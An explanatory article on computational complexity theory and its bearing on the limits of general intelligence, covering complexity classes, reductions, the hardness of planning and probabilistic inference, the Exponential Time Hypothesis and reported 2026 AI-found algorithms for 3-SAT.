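# Computational complexity, shared problem-solving methods and the limits of general intelligence

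## Complexity classes and the question they raise about general intelligence

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve a problem, and how fast those requirements grow as the problem gets bigger. It developed out of computability theory, in which Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing established in the 1930s what a machine can compute at all. Aaronson recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that once computers became widely available in the 1960s, researchers saw that almost everything they wanted to compute was computable in Turing's sense, so they needed to know which problems a machine could solve in a feasible amount of time. The theory bears on intelligence because any problem solver, human or artificial, has limited time and memory.

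### Problems, size and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many possible inputs, and an instance is that question asked about one input. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem "Is this number prime?" Most of the theory concerns decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer. Theorists define difficulty for whole problems, not single instances, because a program could store the answer to any one instance.

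The size of an input, usually written n, is the length of its description. For a number, this means how many digits it has, not how large it is. A 60-digit binary number can be greater than the age of the universe in seconds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. Looking for a factor of a number by dividing it by every smaller number takes work proportional to the number itself, so each extra binary digit doubles the work. Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers share a factor needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Although both methods use only division, the first becomes impractical for numbers that Euclid's method can still handle almost instantly.

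An algorithm's running time is the number of basic steps it takes on the worst input of size n. Running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ, where adding one item to the input roughly doubles the number of steps. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so 5n² and 500n² count as the same rate of growth.

In 1965, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed counting a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time. This definition has two technical advantages. The first is that all reasonable computer designs can simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so whether a problem counts as feasible does not depend on the choice of machine. The second is that a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another polynomial-time algorithm still runs in polynomial time. Aaronson grants that the definition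 counts an algorithm with n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient and one with 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient, although anybody would rather run the second. He replies that polynomial algorithms have turned out to be usable in practice, and exponential ones unusable, often enough for theorists to equate polynomial time with feasibility.

### What exponential growth does to a fast machine

The table compares how long a machine performing a billion steps a second would need to run a method that takes n² steps and one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

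| Items (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 0.9 microseconds | 1 second |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The last figure is nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware does little to help the 2ⁿ method. In one day the machine can handle 46 items, and a machine a thousand times faster can handle 56, because each extra item doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. With the n² method, the same upgrade raises the daily limit from about 9 million items to about 290 million, a factor of about 32, the square root of a thousand.

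A better method can speed up a computation far more than a better machine can, though the running time may still grow exponentially. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether a round trip through all the towns on a list can be kept within a stated length, given the distances between them. Trying every order of 20 towns means checking about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ tours, which would take 77 years at a billion tours a second. In 1962 Richard Bellman found a way to build long tours out of stored solutions for shorter ones, which takes about 2ⁿn² steps for n towns. At a billion steps a second, that is less than half a second for 20 towns but 89 years for 50.

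### The main classes

A complexity class is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve within a stated limit on how fast its use of time, memory or another resource grows as the input gets larger. This section covers the classes that matter most for judging an unfamiliar problem, and the problems that lie outside all of them.

| Class | What it contains | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves | Is there a road from one town to another of at most 100 km? |
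| NP | Problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that one can check in polynomial time | Is there a round trip through all these towns of at most 1,000 km? |
| coNP | Problems whose no-answers have such a certificate | Is every round trip through these towns longer than 1,000 km? |
| #P | Counting problems: how many valid certificates does an instance have? | How many round trips of at most 1,000 km are there? |
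| PSPACE | Problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take | Can Black force a win in Go on an n × n board, if play ends after n² rounds? |
| EXPTIME | Problems solvable in time 2 to a fixed power of n | Can White force a win in chess on an n × n board, with no cap on the number of moves? |
| Undecidable | Problems that no algorithm solves for every input, with any amount of time | Will this computer program ever stop running? |

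A certificate is evidence that lets anyone confirm a yes-answer quickly and whose length is at most polynomial in the input size. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* retells the case of a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. The tour was 855,597 units long on a mathematical map. The ordered list of places is a certificate that a tour of this length exists, since anyone can check that each place occurs once and add up the distances. The list does not show that no shorter tour exists. By June 2003 the researchers had established that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, but they did not prove that Helsgaun's was the shortest until 20 May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Nobody knows a form of certificate that is always short for answers of the kind "no, nothing better exists",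 and most theorists believe there is none.

The classes nest inside one another. Every problem in P also belongs to NP and coNP, because a checker that can compute the answer in polynomial time doesn't need a certificate. NP and coNP both lie within PSPACE, because a machine can try the possible certificates one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. The machine can also count the valid certificates this way, so polynomial memory is enough for #P. The answer to the corresponding NP question is yes exactly when that count is above zero. PSPACE lies within EXPTIME, since a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations and must halt before it repeats one. In symbols, P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME.

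Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that machines given sufficiently more time can always solve more problems, which implies that P and EXPTIME differ. Chess on an n × n board without a move limit is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. Because P and EXPTIME differ, at least one of the three inclusions between them must be strict, but nobody has proved which. Even P ≠ NP, which nearly all complexity theorists assume, is still a conjecture, and Eurasia Review notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists it as unsolved.

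A short proof shows that the halting problem, determining whether a given program stops, is undecidable. Suppose a program H could always solve it. We could then write a second program, D, that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Turing's 1937 argument does not depend on speed or memory, so it applies to any future machine as well.

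### Reductions and NP-completeness

Theorists have found it extremely difficult to prove outright that a problem is hard, but they can compare problems using reductions. A reduction efficiently translates any instance of one problem into an instance of another that has the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, then a fast solver for B can also solve A quickly, so B is at least as hard as A.

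The central result is that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Cook (1971) proved this in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. The proof takes an idealised machine that guesses a certificate and then checks it, and introduces variables that record, for each step of the run, the symbol on each square of the memory tape, the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. Clauses then require the run to begin with the given input, each step to follow correctly from the one before, and the last step to accept. Some assignment makes the resulting formula true exactly when some guess leads the machine to accept. The run has polynomially many steps, so the formula has polynomial length.

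A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. SAT was the first natural example of an NP-complete problem. Leonid Levin, in the Soviet Union, reached the concept independently. According to Johnson's *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (2012), Richard Karp was the first to demonstrate how widely it applies. Karp's *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) showed that for 21 well-known problems of packing, routing, matching and scheduling, either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete by the same kind of argument.

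One example of the method translates 3-SAT into a problem about inviting guests. 3-SAT is a restricted form of SAT in which the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and each clause offers three alternatives, such as "p or q or not r". In the guest problem, a host wants to invite a certain number of people from a list without including any two who are on bad terms. (Textbooks call this the independent set problem.) To translate a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, we create three guests for each clause, each labelled with one of its alternatives, and put all three on bad terms with one another. We then put every guest labelled "p" on bad terms with every guest labelled "not p", and do the same for the other variables. The question of whether the formula can be satisfied becomes the question of whether the host can invite m guests.

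If so, exactly one guest comes from each clause, and no two of them contradict each other, so making their labels true satisfies every clause. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one alternative true in each clause, and inviting one such guest per clause gives a party of m. The translation needs only 3m guests and takes little time. A fast method for guest lists would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT and, by Cook's theorem, for every problem in NP. Cook concluded that looking for a polynomial-time method for such problems is probably fruitless. He also conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm recognises the formulas that are true under every assignment, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

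### From proofs to intelligence

The link between this kind of hardness and thinking is older than complexity theory. In the letter *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) asked how quickly a machine could find proofs. He wrote that it is easy to build a machine that decides whether a given logical formula has a proof of n symbols. He defined φ(n) as the most steps the machine needs for any formula, and asked how fast φ(n) grows for the best possible machine.

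Gödel asked because Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary formula has a proof, however long. Limiting proofs to n symbols makes the question decidable, since a machine can try every string of that length, but for n = 1,000 there are at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. If φ(n) grew only like n or n², machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. The mathematician could pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the question further.

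Gödel considered such slow growth "entirely possible". The only lower bound he could see was that φ(n) grows at least in proportion to n, which Buss (1995) later proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*. He also knew of other finite problems where a clever method beats trial and error by as wide a margin, and he wondered whether testing a number for primality was one. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena showed that it is when they published a polynomial-time test in 2004. By contrast, the problem of finding proofs of limited length is NP-complete when suitably formalised. The letter came to light only in the late 1980s, and Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, says its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. In modern terms, if P = NP, a machine could find any proof of reasonable length in polynomial time.

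Aaronson applies the same distinction to intelligence. John Lucas and Roger Penrose had argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Aaronson's reply starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a program. He limits the conversation to 10²⁰ bits, which is generous because people form a view of each other's minds after very little conversation. A finite table could then list every possible history of such a conversation, along with the reply a particular person would give to each. A very simple machine could pass the test by looking up replies in this table, so computability theory does not rule out a machine passing.

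A lookup table that passes the Turing test by storing a reply to every possible conversation history would be too large to build. A conversation of n bits has up to 2ⁿ possible histories. At 300 bits, which is fewer than 40 typed characters, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computability theory treats the table and a compact program that gives the same replies as equivalent. Complexity theory distinguishes them, because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while an efficient program would grow only polynomially. Anyone who argues that no computer could pass the test must therefore claim either that every passing program is about as inefficient as the table, or that finding an efficient one would take exponential effort. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that every such program must be so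 inefficient, and little hope of proving it.

Other writers had already gone further in reply to John Searle's argument that a program could pass the test without understanding anything. They said that a compact program can pass only if it contains concepts and abilities to learn and reason, which the table lacks. Aaronson finds this claim interesting but declines to endorse it.

He also sees no reason to believe that humans solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Factoring large numbers, for instance, is in NP, and people are worse at it than computers. People may do better on special cases whose structure they can recognise. A person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon per hole, whereas the SAT programs of 2011, given the same fact as a formula, would try placements for an exponential number of steps.

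In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not specify how much work each round of design would take. If that work resembles a problem that can only be solved in 2ⁿ steps for n items, a system that doubles its speed can handle only one more item in the same time, and a system that becomes a thousand times faster can handle about ten more. Some writers have concluded that no explosion can happen. *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes each premise of that inference. The dispute raises the question of whether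 an intelligent system's progress is bounded if its tasks are hard in the complexity theorist's sense, and which tasks, methods and instances would have to be hard for the bound to matter.

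## Placing an unfamiliar problem in a complexity class

An argument that hardness limits an intelligent system has to start from particular tasks and establish how hard each one is. To place an unfamiliar task in a complexity class, we can go through five steps:

1. Write the task as a problem, stating what counts as an input and what output each input requires.
2. If the task is to find the best of something, turn it into a yes-or-no question with a bound. "What is the shortest plan?" becomes "Is there a plan of at most k steps?"
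3. Look for an upper bound on the difficulty. A polynomial-time algorithm puts the problem in P, and a short certificate for yes-answers puts it in NP.
4. Look for a lower bound, by reducing a problem of known hardness to the new one.
5. Check how the input describes the situation, since a compact description can move the same task into a much harder class.

Asking whether some solution meets a given bound, instead of asking for the best value, loses little because a few yes-or-no answers are enough to find that value. If the shortest plan has at most 1,000 steps, ten questions are enough to find its length, since each answer halves the remaining range.

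A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. PSPACE-complete problems are therefore the hardest in PSPACE, just as NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Sometimes the known bounds don't settle how hard a problem is. For example, deciding whether a number has a factor below a given size is in NP, but nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for it or a proof that it is NP-hard.

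### A worked example: assigning variables to registers

Registers are the few storage slots inside a processor, which it can read much faster than main memory. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, tries to keep a program's variables in registers. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at the same time.

The natural task is to use as few registers as possible. The yes-or-no version takes a program and a number k, and the answer is yes if k registers are enough to give each variable a fixed register, with no two variables sharing one while both are in use. This problem is in NP because a list of the variables and their registers is a short certificate for a yes answer. A checker can go through the program and confirm in polynomial time that variables in use at the same time have different registers.

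For the lower bound, we draw a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that are in use at the same time. Assigning k registers means giving each point one of k colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is graph colouring, which is NP-complete for three or more colours.

Translating register assignment into graph colouring shows that a fast colouring method would also assign registers quickly. It does not yet show that register assignment is hard, because programs might only produce graphs that are easy to colour. This is true of programs without branches or loops. Each variable is in use for one unbroken stretch, so a compiler can work from top to bottom, give each new variable any free register, and use the fewest registers possible.

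Gregory Chaitin supplied the missing direction in 1981 by showing how to build a program for any graph. *Register Allocation* (Bouchez, Darte and Rastello, 2006) describes his construction. The program has one variable for each point of the graph and an extra variable, x. For each line between two points u and v, it has a block of code that sets u, v and x. For each point u, it has a block that reads u and x and returns a result. The program starts by jumping to one of the line blocks, and from there it can continue to the block for either of that line's two points.

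At the end of that line block, the program may still need either u or v, so both must be in registers, along with x. Variables whose points have no line between them are never in use together. So the program's graph is the original graph plus a point for x joined to all the others. The original graph needs at most k colours exactly when the program needs at most k + 1 registers. For example, if four points form a ring, opposite points can share a colour, so two colours and three registers are enough. If every pair is joined, the graph needs four colours and the program needs five registers. Since the program is only about as long as the description of the graph, a fast method for registers would give a fast method for colouring. The register problem is therefore NP-complete for four or more registers.

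Bouchez and colleagues complain that most papers on the subject open by claiming more than this. Chaitin's version requires each variable to stay in one register throughout, but compilers can also copy a value from one register to another partway through, and can insert small blocks of code to do the copying. If both are allowed, three registers are enough for every program that Chaitin's construction produces, including the one that needed five, because none has more than three values in use at once. If each instruction sets only one variable, as is usual, k registers are enough exactly when the program never has more than k values in use at once, and a compiler can check this quickly.

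The problem remains NP-complete if the compiler may copy values but may not insert blocks. Choosing which values to move to main memory when the registers run out, so that the program slows down as little as possible, is also hard. "Register allocation is NP-complete" is thus true of only some versions of the task. In any version, real programs are often easier than the worst case.

### How the input describes the world

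The length of a program's text is a reasonable measure of the size of a register problem, but size is harder to measure for an agent acting in a world with many possible states. A standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state with known probabilities. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

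Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best policy is P-complete. An ordinary computer can therefore do it in polynomial time, though many processors working in parallel probably cannot make it dramatically faster. The result assumes that the input lists the whole world. In the format that Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) describe in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, the table of probabilities has N × N × M entries for N states and M actions, so a world with 1,000 states and 10 actions needs 10 million entries.

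Even with full tables, one number in the input can change the class. The standard method, value iteration, computes the best achievable reward with one step left, then with two, and so on up to the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent will take. A horizon of a million steps takes seven digits to write but requires a million rounds, and each further digit multiplies the rounds by ten. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete when the input gives the horizon as a binary number, settling a question open since 1987. Because P and EXPTIME differ, no method can solve every instance of this version in polynomial time.

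Describing the states compactly has a similar effect. STRIPS, a planning language, describes a state by a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Thirty facts give about a billion states. If the input listed all these states and the moves between them, planning would mean finding a path through a graph, which takes time polynomial in the size of that input. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete when the input contains only the facts and actions.

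The shortest plan may have exponentially many steps, so a plan can't serve as a short certificate here. Bylander's upper bound relies instead on reusing memory. To test whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, an algorithm tries every state as a midpoint. For each one, it checks whether N/2 steps are enough to reach the midpoint, then reuses the same memory to check the second half. With 30 facts, this halving goes about 30 levels deep, and each level stores only a few 30-bit states, so the search needs very little memory, though it may take an extremely long time.

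To prove the lower bound, Bylander translated the rules of any machine with polynomial memory into STRIPS actions. Each action's preconditions give the machine's internal state, the position of its reading head and the symbol there, and the action's postconditions give what the machine does next. A plan that reaches the goal corresponds to a run in which the machine accepts.

Compact descriptions can make problems harder well beyond planning. Suppose a graph is given as a small circuit that takes the numbers of two points and outputs whether a line joins them. Checking whether the graph has any lines is trivial with a full list of its lines, but NP-hard with the circuit. The proof in *A Survey of the Complexity of Succinctly Encoded Problems* (2016) turns a SAT formula into a circuit that joins one special point to point y exactly when y, read as a string of true and false values, satisfies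 the formula. The graph therefore has a line exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Galperin and Wigderson, who began this research in *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983), could find no nontrivial graph property that remained solvable in polynomial time.

Many NP-complete problems become NEXP-complete in this compact format. NEXP is like NP, except that certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time. One example is the guest-list problem, in which a host must avoid inviting people who are on bad terms with each other. The compact version provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, while the same conclusion for the ordinary version depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

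Planning in a world with a billion states takes the same work whether the world is described in a few lines or a billion entries, but complexity theory measures that work relative to the length of the description. The compact description is the relevant input for an agent that could never write out the full list. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* (Rintanen, 2001) found that compact descriptions generally raise the complexity of planning exponentially, for example from polynomial to exponential time. The name of a task therefore does not determine its class. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) classified many variants of this one model and found classes from logarithmic to exponential space.

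### The classes of an agent's tasks

Agents rarely see the whole state of the world, and partial observation makes planning harder. An agent that observes nothing can only follow a fixed list of actions. If the horizon is no longer than the number of states, this list is a short certificate, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is NP-complete. An agent with partial observations needs a plan that covers every possible sequence of observations, and there are exponentially many. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version is PSPACE-complete.

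Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that planning under partial observation is undecidable when there is no limit on the horizon. An agent that cannot see the state has to work with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a search through them may never repeat one or reach a point where it can safely stop. Achilleos (2026) proves a similar result for planning about knowledge in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*. Even when actions change only what agents know, not the facts themselves, no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence of them reaches a given goal.

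Forming the right belief is also hard. A Bayesian network describes uncertain variables by specifying how the probability of each depends on a few others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating probabilities in such a network is NP-hard. His proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network in which a fair coin sets each variable, further nodes compute whether each clause holds, and a last node is true when all the clauses hold. The probability that the last node is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, for n variables. Calculating it exactly therefore amounts to counting the satisfying assignments, which is #P-hard. Dan Roth developed this connection between counting and reasoning in 1996.

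The problem remains hard even when an approximate answer is enough. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that deciding whether a probability is above zero is already NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee an estimate within, say, a factor of two, because that estimate would have to be zero exactly when the true probability is zero. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard even to estimate a probability, given some evidence, to within a fixed error of less than one half. Shimony (1994) showed in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that finding the single most probable explanation of the evidence is also NP-hard.

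The difficulty of a problem can still depend on the required output. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under standard assumptions, a program can efficiently draw random samples from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently compute. An agent that only needs plausible examples may therefore face an easier problem than one that needs probabilities.

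The table includes three more results. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) classifies planning with uncertain outcomes in a compactly described world. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied how hard it is to fit a tiny neural network to labelled examples, and Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein classified chess in 1981.

| Task | Class | Exact version | Source |
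|---|---|---|---|
| Acting when the state is visible | P-complete | Full tables; the horizon is infinite, or finite and at most polynomial in the input size | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| The same, with a long horizon | EXPTIME-complete | Full tables; the horizon is a binary number | Balaji and colleagues |
| The same, in a compactly described world | EXPTIME-complete | Facts and actions instead of tables; no restriction on the size of the plan | Littman and colleagues |
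| Finding any plan | PSPACE-complete | STRIPS with a known starting state and certain outcomes | Bylander |
| Acting on partial observations | PSPACE-complete | Full tables; the horizon is at most the number of states | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| The same, without a time limit | Undecidable | Does some policy achieve more than a stated value? | Madani and colleagues |
| Planning what agents will know | Undecidable | Actions change knowledge only and have simple preconditions | Achilleos |
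| Calculating a probability exactly | #P-hard | Any Bayesian network | Cooper; Roth |
| Estimating a probability | NP-hard | Probability given evidence, with a fixed error below one half | Dagum and Luby |
| Finding the most probable explanation | NP-hard | Any Bayesian network, even with a short description | Shimony |
| Fitting a three-node neural network | NP-complete | Do any weights fit every example? Two hidden units and one output unit, all with hard thresholds; n inputs | Blum and Rivest |
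| Winning at chess | EXPTIME-complete | n × n board, any starting position, no limit on moves | Fraenkel and Lichtenstein |

### Common errors

People trying to prove a problem hard often reduce in the wrong direction. Writing a staff rota problem as a SAT formula shows that a SAT solver can draw up the rota, but it doesn't show that the task is hard. Every problem in P also reduces to SAT, including deciding whether a number is even. A hardness proof would have to turn every SAT formula into a rota problem, as Chaitin turned every graph into a program.

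Another mistake is to classify a more general problem than the one at hand. In the blocks world, a classic test for planning programs, a robot has to rearrange stacks of blocks. We can write this problem in STRIPS, and planning in STRIPS is PSPACE-complete in general. But a blocks-world plan is easy to find, because the robot can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

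Restricting a problem makes it easier only if the restriction removes the source of the hardness. Bylander found that STRIPS planning remains PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. If actions can make facts true but never false, the problem becomes NP-complete. It is in NP because no plan needs more steps than there are facts, so a proposed plan can be checked in polynomial time. If each action has one postcondition and its preconditions only require facts to be true, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

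Complexity classes also do not apply to a single finite instance, since a program could store the answer. Even all the positions on an 8 × 8 chessboard would fit in a finite table, so the EXPTIME result for n × n boards does not establish how much work ordinary chess requires. To learn how hard one large instance is, we need to estimate how many steps an instance of that size and kind takes.

### Whether intelligence has a complexity class

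Placing a problem in a complexity class requires a defined input and output, and intelligence has neither. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay from a venture capital firm, uses this point to object to arguments about superintelligent AI. It argues that mathematics and computer science have no concept of intelligence that anyone could prove theorems about, whereas hardness has a precise meaning and applies to every solver, however clever. The essay proposes using hard problems to contain AI systems, as cryptographers use them against attackers, and predicts that naturally occurring hard problems will constrain such systems even without these barriers.

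Pebblebed's essay is right that intelligence is not a defined problem, but this undermines its expectation about natural barriers, because no hardness result can directly bound something that is not a defined problem. A result about the travelling salesman problem limits a system only if the system needs exact answers to large and difficult instances of that problem. Anyone who expects hardness results to limit AI systems would have to name the tasks those systems cannot avoid and show that the instances they face are hard. The essay also describes NP-complete problems as those with answers that are easy to check but that nobody knows how to find efficiently. That description also fits factoring, which nobody has shown to be NP-complete.

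We can instead break intelligence down into tasks such as planning, inference and learning, and classify each one. Bylander concludes from doing so that a theory requiring intractable computations cannot explain the intelligence of creatures, because they do not have time for such computations. People make plans with partial information, even though the general problem is undecidable. They must therefore be solving restricted versions of it, or accepting plans that are sometimes poor or fail. A machine can do the same, so the entries in the table rule out a planner that is always right, but not one that plans better than people.

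## Checking which unproven assumptions a hardness claim rests on

Placing a task in a class such as NP-complete or PSPACE-complete only compares it with other problems. To conclude that every method for the task is slow, we also need to know that the hardest problems in the class take a long time to solve. For most classes, this is a conjecture. Complexity theorists call a lower bound conditional if its proof relies on an unproven assumption, and unconditional if it doesn't.

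### What theorists have proved and what they assume

The main source of unconditional bounds is the time hierarchy theorem, Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 result that machines with sufficiently more time can solve more problems. Its proof adds a time limit to the argument that the halting problem is undecidable. A program D takes the text of another program M as input, runs M on that text for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and outputs the opposite of M's answer if M finishes. No polynomial-time program can agree with D on every input, because D gives the opposite answer when the input is that program's own text. If the text is too short for M to finish within 2ⁿ steps, we can add comments until it is long enough. D itself runs in exponential time, so the problem it solves is in EXPTIME but not in P.

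D's problem reduces to chess on an n × n board, as every problem in EXPTIME does, so this version of chess has no polynomial-time algorithm either. Few hardness claims have a proof like this, which doesn't rest on unproven assumptions.

| Hardness claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| No program can always tell whether a program halts | Proved |
| Chess on an n × n board has no polynomial-time algorithm | Proved |
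| STRIPS planning has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE |
| The travelling salesman problem has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables | Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) |
| SAT with long clauses takes nearly 2ⁿ steps | Strong ETH |
| No efficient program can break a well-designed cipher | At least that one-way functions exist |

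Strong ETH implies ETH, ETH implies P ≠ NP, and P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE, so of claims resting on these four assumptions, one that rests on strong ETH is the most likely to lose its support. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. They can exist only if P ≠ NP, but P ≠ NP would not guarantee that they do.

Proving P ≠ NP is difficult partly because a proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has invented. An article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove this by showing that SAT requires close to 2ⁿ steps. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument rests on an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms. The main reason to believe P ≠ NP is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem in more than fifty years of work,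 even though these problems turn up in logistics, biology, chip design and many other fields.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would establish only that 3-SAT takes more than polynomial time. The true cost could still be anywhere from barely above polynomial to fully exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH, a more precise conjecture: there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in O(2^(εn)) steps. (The O means "up to a constant factor".)

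The conjecture came after a series of algorithms faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the mathematics consultant John D. Cook (2026) describes one that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published in 1985. It branches on the ways to satisfy a clause. In the worst case, one branch settles one variable and the other settles two, so the running time for n variables is the sum of the running times for n − 1 and n − 2. The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule, so the running time grows like powers of the golden ratio, about 1.618.

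In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a faster, randomised method. It starts from a random assignment, picks a clause that fails, flips one of that clause's three variables at random, and repeats this 3n times. If a solution exists, one such walk finds it with probability at least about (3/4)ⁿ, so about (4/3)ⁿ walks are enough. Thomas Hansen, Haim Kaplan, Or Zamir and Uri Zwick reduced the figure for randomised methods to about 1.307ⁿ in 2019.

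The table shows how many variables each method can handle in a day at a billion steps a second, if we ignore polynomial factors.

| Method | Steps | As a power of 2 | Variables in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every assignment | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ | 46 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer, 1985 | 1.618ⁿ | 2^(0.694n) | 66 |
| Schöning, 1999 | 1.333ⁿ | 2^(0.415n) | 111 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2019 | 1.307ⁿ | 2^(0.386n) | 119 |

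In a given amount of time, the 2019 method can handle about 2.6 (1/0.386) times as many variables as trying every assignment. Each improvement lowered the coefficient of n in the exponent. If ETH is true, no algorithm can lower it below a certain positive value.

The strong form of ETH holds that the number in front of n in the exponent gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the permitted clause length k increases. Vyas and Williams noted in *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that all known approaches to SAT took 2^(n(1 − 1/O(k))) steps, so their saving in the exponent shrank roughly in proportion to 1/k.

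### The algorithms of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, a manuscript containing a proof found by one of its AI models. Anthropic followed within hours with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the work of its model Claude. 2^o(n) means subexponential time, in which the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both companies' models reached the result on 16 October.

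Both algorithms count a formula's satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. They work for every fixed clause length, so they also contradict strong ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). The factor multiplying n in the exponent is now a constant times log log n / √log n, which tends to zero extremely slowly as n grows.

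A different algorithm for each ε would be enough to refute ETH as Impagliazzo and Paturi stated it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes this version from uniform ETH, the weaker conjecture that no single algorithm runs in subexponential time. Brunner and colleagues' formula describes single algorithms, which would refute both versions.

A 3-SAT formula can have far more clauses than variables, so Anthropic's algorithm first splits it into sparser formulas, using a technique from 2001 called sparsification. If many clauses contain "p or q", the algorithm considers two cases. If "p or q" is true, that one short clause can replace them all. If p and q are both false, each of those clauses shrinks to its one remaining alternative. Repeating this produces sparser formulas that have no solutions in common, so the algorithm can count each one's solutions separately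 and add the results.

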